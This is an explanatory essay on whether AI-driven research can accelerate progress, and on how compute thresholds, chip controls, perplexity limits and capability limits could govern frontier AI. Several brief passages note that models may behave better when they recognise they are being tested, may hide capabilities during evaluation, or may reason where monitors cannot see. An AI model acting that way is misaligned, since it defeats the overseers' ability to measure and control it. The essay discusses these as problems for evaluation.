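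The opposing argument starts from the need to test ideas:

1. Researchers can't tell which ideas work without running experiments.
2. Small experiments don't reliably show what will work in the largest models, so important tests have to be close to full size.
3. Neither better ideas nor more careful planning can replace most of these tests.

If finding better algorithms takes a lot of compute, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips, and a slowdown in compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress.

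Evidence that AI can do AI research has grown quickly. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. They calculate that the computers of one leading developer, which employs thousands of people, could eventually run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They also note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

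The remaining human work could matter a great deal. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling on research capacity when people still have to do some of the tasks. If AI does a share α of them and has unlimited compute, capacity can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the human workforce, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another. The formula applies when σ is below 1. If people still do 10% of the tasks, research capacity can rise at most 100-fold when σ is 0.5, and only 10-fold when σ is close to 0 and every task is indispensable.

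Economists use a number called r to summarise whether the returns to research outweigh its growing difficulty. It is roughly how many times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r is above 1 and AI does all the research, the AI workforce grows faster than the work gets harder, and progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

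Those are estimates from limited historical data, and others interpret the data differently. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. The speedrun mildly supports the optimists, because the labour needed for each 1% gain stayed roughly steady, but it covers a short period and one very small model.

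*Can labour replace compute?* This is the premise on which the two arguments conflict most directly. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model the speed at which algorithms improve as

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, and θ is a constant. F combines research compute K with human or AI research labour L. φ describes how past progress affects the search for new ideas, and λ accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work at once. σ measures how easily labour can replace compute.

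The table shows how research effort, F, changes if labour grows 100-fold while compute stays fixed, assuming the two have equal weight. The last column gives the condition for an intelligence explosion.

| σ | Increase in research effort | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | φ > 1 |
| 1 | 10-fold | φ + λ/2 > 1 |
| 2 | 30-fold | φ + λ > 1 |

When σ is below 1, even unlimited labour can't raise research effort beyond a fixed ceiling. An explosion is then possible only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because it would mean a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI.

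Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily labour and compute replace each other, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. The companies bought much more compute per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58 and suggests that the two replace each other easily. But frontier models also grew enormously in those years, so the companies may have bought compute because each useful experiment required more of it. When Whitfill and Wu counted the near-frontier experiments a company could afford, instead of its raw compute, σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

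Neither figure is strong evidence. Both rest on only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Companies rarely publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so the data can't show a company choosing to run more or fewer.

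The dispute therefore depends largely on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, and machine learning contests provide some evidence. In DataComp-LM, training datasets ranked in much the same order when tested on small models as on larger ones. Small tests of architectures and optimizers have been less reliable, and could have led researchers to reject residual connections or expect too much of Muon. A shortage of compute might therefore hold back new methods more than it holds back data work, which has produced the largest measured pretraining gains since 2019.

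Patel, a podcaster who co-wrote the study comparing old and new datasets, argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI systems should be able to do the research that improves pretraining data. He says the data has improved mainly because of better filtering and artificial text, which machine learning researchers can produce without expertise in other subjects. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, replies that most of the difficulty is in defining a measure of progress that a system can't game. Patel answers that prediction error on unseen text is already a good measure for pretraining, and that new video games or open mathematics problems could test more general abilities. Those tests would be harder to game than a fixed benchmark, but they cover only abilities that are easy to score.

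### Is progress already accelerating?

The best direct evidence comes from inside one company, Anthropic. A small team spent 11 weeks studying its models, computing power, staffing and surveys for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary of the results, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the difference. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research.

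The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the report as a sign that AI could be fully improving itself in less than a year. This goes further than the evidence, because Anthropic's compute was still growing during the study. The result shows that progress can speed up without *faster* growth in compute, but not what would happen if compute stopped growing.

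*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) illustrates this uncertainty. It is a late-November discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the ImageNet study of algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. He expects progress to then become much faster and quickly remove current weaknesses, such as AI's need for so much data. Erdil doubts that AI could keep speeding up its own research for long with fixed compute and roughly fixed data. He gives a software-only singularity a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

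Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He was more sceptical in an earlier interview with Patel, which opened with a chapter titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". The two now agree that even Erdil's probability is high enough to require serious planning.

Whichever side of the argument is right, some measured algorithmic progress comes from old inventions that become more valuable as training runs grow. This progress would stop if the runs stopped growing, however many researchers there were. Only the rest depends on whether AI labour can replace experiments.

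### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have recently erred mostly by expecting too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions by AI researchers, company leaders, the public, superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and himself:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
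|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured in human working time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
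| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were already higher than most people's. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Events have moved at 70–90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, which many readers had considered extreme, so Kokotajlo's record deserves some weight. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

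Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts underestimated progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected benchmark scores to rise by similar amounts each year. On an S-shaped curve like the one in the *Rosetta Stone* formula, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can climb very quickly.

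These are good reasons to take fast trends seriously, but they provide little evidence about whether ideas or compute drove the trends. Compute kept growing throughout the 18 months, so the forecasters who expected AI to speed up its own research and those who expected bigger training runs to keep working could both have been right. A sharp slowdown in compute growth would make it possible to tell the two explanations apart, but none of these forecasts covers a period with one.

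## What the decomposition implies for governance

A government could cause such a slowdown deliberately by restricting advanced chips. How much that would achieve depends on where progress comes from, because developers also need other things that are harder to control:

| Source of progress | Who controls it | How visible it is | Tried or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and training runs | Chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers | Large data centres are hard to hide, but their use is harder to check | Export controls, compute thresholds |
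| Data and distillation | AI developers | Developers rarely describe their training text in detail | Less access to the strongest models |
| Published methods | Nobody, once they are public | Anyone can read them | Bans on some research |
| Staff and unpublished know-how | AI developers and the staff themselves | Outsiders see very little | Tighter security, audits |
| Capability of the finished model | The developer, until it releases the weights | Testers can measure it if they have access | Capability limits, independent testing |

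Better training text has produced the largest measured gains in pretraining since 2019, but governments have few ways to limit it. Much of the raw text is public, and a simple classifier can filter it well. Distillation, which trains a model on a larger model's answers, is easier to limit because the company running the larger model can close suspicious accounts. But it can be hard to tell a customer collecting training data from one just asking a lot of questions.

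Know-how moves when people change jobs. California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, generally doesn't let employers enforce non-compete agreements, so engineers can use the same skills at a rival even if better security prevents theft. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six companies agreed with the White House in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but the accord is voluntary.

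### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which models need stricter rules. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold or change the threshold itself.

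California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs, counting the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of these models must also publish a safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold.

Compute is convenient for this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. It also corresponds to physical hardware. An H100 GPU running at 40% of its theoretical speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a run of 10^26 FLOPs would occupy about 32,000 H100s for three months. A run of 10^25 FLOPs would need about 3,200 in the same time.

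All three laws set their thresholds per model, so a company's total research compute can be far above a threshold while each of its models stays below it.

### How quickly a threshold erodes

Algorithmic progress weakens a fixed compute threshold, because developers can reach the same capability with less and less compute. If the compute needed falls g-fold a year, it falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln g years. The table applies this formula to three rates, one each from small models, published language-model results and benchmark scores. The last column is for a capability that needed 10^26 FLOPs in September 2025, when SB 53 became law.

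| Gain in efficiency per year | Time until 10^25 FLOPs is enough | FLOPs needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 4.9 years | 5.7 × 10^25 |
| 2.8-fold | 2.2 years | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 1.2 × 10^25 |

The 6-fold rate is probably the most relevant here because it directly tracks what models can do, which is what regulators care about. But the estimate, by Ho and colleagues, is very uncertain, and part of it reflects longer reasoning, which uses extra compute when a model answers. None of the three laws counts that compute towards its threshold.

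A developer who only wants to copy an existing ability may progress faster still. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability will fall about 20-fold over a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. At 20-fold, the drop from 10^26 to 10^25 takes about nine months, but the interval allows anything from five months to more than three years.

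Cutting the threshold tenfold offsets the erosion only temporarily. At the 6-fold rate, models with the same capability would fall below the new threshold after another 1.3 years. Each cut also brings in smaller developers, including some whose models are far from the frontier, unless the law exempts them by revenue or some other test.

### Frontier models below the threshold

Erosion would matter less if the most capable models kept exceeding the threshold, because the rules would still cover whoever first built something dangerous. Evidence from Anthropic suggests that these models may not keep exceeding it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, reports the company's pretraining losses.

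According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above that figure, even with no limit on the pace of its research.

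A comparison with older models makes this plausible. Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOPs. A Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs therefore used less than five times as much, yet the best models of 2026 can do far more than GPT-4 could. However, "algorithmic" here covers data, tuning and reinforcement learning as well as new methods, so Kaplan's claim doesn't show that new methods accounted for most of the progress.

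The word "most" also allows exceptions. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's statement would still be true if the company's strongest models, such as Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26 FLOPs. In that case, a threshold at that level might still cover the models that matter most.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOPs. Co-founder Sam McCandlish says this would probably affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes its training is more efficient. He also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

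Smaller training runs are a problem for international agreements too. backslashN discusses *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal that would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every computing cluster big enough to exploit them. The less compute a dangerous model needs, the more clusters inspectors would have to find.

### Do chip controls still work?

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Sanderson and colleagues argue that hardware controls can slow progress but can't prevent all of it, because more efficient algorithms reduce the computing power needed. Besides their small training experiments, they cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better, took 30.8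 million GPU-hours on H100s, about eleven times as many.

The comparison doesn't isolate algorithms, since the two companies also used different data and numerical precision. DeepSeek's chief executive did not think better methods had made the controls irrelevant. He said money wasn't a constraint for the company, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". V3 also used a mixture-of-experts design, which Sanderson and colleagues class among the techniques that help most in large runs.

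Techniques that help more at larger scale are the main reason to think chip controls could become more effective. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest reconstructed gains grow with compute, and infer that algorithmic progress has benefited developers with a lot of compute more than smaller ones. A developer with few chips can read about the same methods but gets less out of them.

Suppose one developer has 100 times as much compute as another. The fitted curves imply that, after subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove, the developer with more compute would have a 27% lower loss if both used LSTMs and a 34% lower loss if both used transformers. The transformer therefore made the same compute advantage moderately more valuable, though this calculation depends on extrapolating from small models.

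Both sides of this dispute can be right, because efficiency gains help followers and leaders at the same time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect from a performance effect. If a leader can use 10^26 FLOPs for a training run and a follower can use 10^24, a tenfold gain in efficiency lets the follower build a model that used to take 10^25 FLOPs (the access effect) and lets the leader build one that would have taken 10^27 (the performance effect).

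If neither budget changes and both developers learn of every improvement, the follower reaches the leader's original level after 9.8 years at a 1.6-fold annual gain, 4.5 years at 2.8-fold, or 2.6 years at 6-fold. Chip controls can therefore delay a capability's spread but not prevent it. Pilz, Heim and Brown want governments to prepare for that spread, for instance by developing defences against harmful models. They also want leading developers to test for new dangers, because those developers will usually encounter them first.

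Chip controls also affect research, while a threshold on individual training runs does not. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A chip shortage could therefore slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use, unless extra researchers can make up for fewer experiments. Either way, Kaplan's figures are a much stronger argument against relying on thresholds for single runs than against controlling the supply of chips.

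### Limits based on perplexity

Another approach is to measure the model instead of what went into it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that companies compare models by perplexity. He also published OpenAI's losses from GPT-3.5 onwards. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.7 means a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens every time.

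Pachocki suggests "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expects new transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732.

A perplexity limit wouldn't erode the way a compute threshold does. Lower loss counts towards the limit whether it comes from a new architecture, cleaner text, better tuning or more chips, so regulators would not need to know how much each contributed. Staff at the evaluator METR welcomed the idea. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Ajeya Cotra calling perplexity a natural thing to track and limit.

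Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit. One is that it misses everything that happens after pretraining. 机器之心 gives the figures for several OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
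| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The reverse can happen too. METR found that OpenAI's loss had fallen 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in capability scores. This is a serious weakness because much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily inflate their pretraining loss. For example, they could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or add a second training objective, without harming the finished product. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a company would lose little. It has more to lose by making a model do worse on a broad set of capability tests, because it must then either sell a worse product or lie about it.

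Finally, Kaplan worries that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which might be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits, misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained model got larger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly acknowledges. Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to notice it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because it was observed. Stronger pretraining also has a known risk, because it lets models reason more without writing the reasoning down where people can monitor it.

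Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models have the same total loss of 600 on a page, but one divides it into 600 tokens and the other into 800, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.75. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would fix that, but the companies would still need to test on the same text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

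The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Limits based on capability

A capability limit applies to the finished model, so it covers every source of progress, including reinforcement learning. But testers can easily underestimate a model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's adapter, so if the limit had been set between those scores, the testers' choice of software would have determined whether the model exceeded it. Models that recognise a test may also hide what they can do, and testers can only run the test after the company already has the model.

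Some proposals would regulate models based on potential harm rather than test scores. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) describes a draft under which the US government could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. This avoids choosing a benchmark, but someone has to predict the harm before it happens, and proving that a threat is imminent could take too long.

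The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, notes that most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. Limiting growth requires a scale on which equal steps represent roughly equal gains in capability. Individual benchmarks don't provide one because their scores follow S-shaped curves.

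*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) suggests controlling what companies do with their compute. Under one option, a company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. It would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so it would gain little by using that share to get ahead of its rivals, and auditors wouldn't have to judge whether a project was really about safety. The government would adjust the percentages according to measured capability.

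This limit would apply to the experiments behind new algorithms, however small the final training run. Its main weakness is that AI could make the remaining 5% much more productive. Lifland and colleagues' alternative addresses this by letting companies use a model for AI research only after a delay, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. Anthropic has discussed a much shorter delay, of some days, before a new internal model starts work on AI capabilities.

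Lifland and colleagues would eventually prefer a limit on risk itself, estimated by independent assessors. Their example is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, which would compound to about 11% over a year. Such a rule would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient algorithm, which a compute threshold can't do. But it would depend heavily on the assessors' judgement, and they accept that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse it.

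A common objection is that American limits would let China win. Lifland and colleagues reply that the limits would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and fewer advances to steal. This reply is more convincing for companies that depend on American models than for those that can make similar discoveries themselves.

### Restricting research

If better algorithms keep weakening every limit on compute, a government might try to slow algorithmic progress. Sanderson and colleagues want oversight to include understanding, anticipating and "potentially guiding" algorithmic research. Researchers at MIRI go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs and ban research that advances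 toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

Enforcement would be difficult because important ideas can first be tested with little compute. Sanderson and colleagues put the training compute for the larger model in the original transformer paper at 2.3 × 10^19 FLOPs. That is less than 1/400,000 of the EU's threshold, and a single H100 could do that much arithmetic in about 16 hours. No system for monitoring data centres would detect such an experiment. Showing that a method works in the largest models takes far more compute, so a limit on large runs could still delay its use.

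Defining what the law prohibits would also be hard. Most of the NanoGPT speedrun's progress up to March 2026 came from shallow and moderate changes, one of which just lowered a single number. A ban on breakthroughs alone would miss most gains of this kind, while one broad enough to include them would cover much of ordinary machine learning, including work that makes models cheaper to run or easier to monitor.

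Banning only publication would slow the spread of new methods to smaller developers and other countries, but the largest companies already keep many of their methods secret and could go on using them. Outside researchers would find it harder to follow what those companies were doing. In the United States, such a ban would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

The case for restricting research is strongest if a few inventions matter far more than everything else and regulators can recognise them early. The transformer meets the first condition, but few people foresaw how much it would matter at scale. Limiting the compute that companies can use for research is more practical, because auditors can count GPU-hours without judging which ideas are dangerous. However, such a limit would do little to stop someone from developing a good idea on only eight GPUs.
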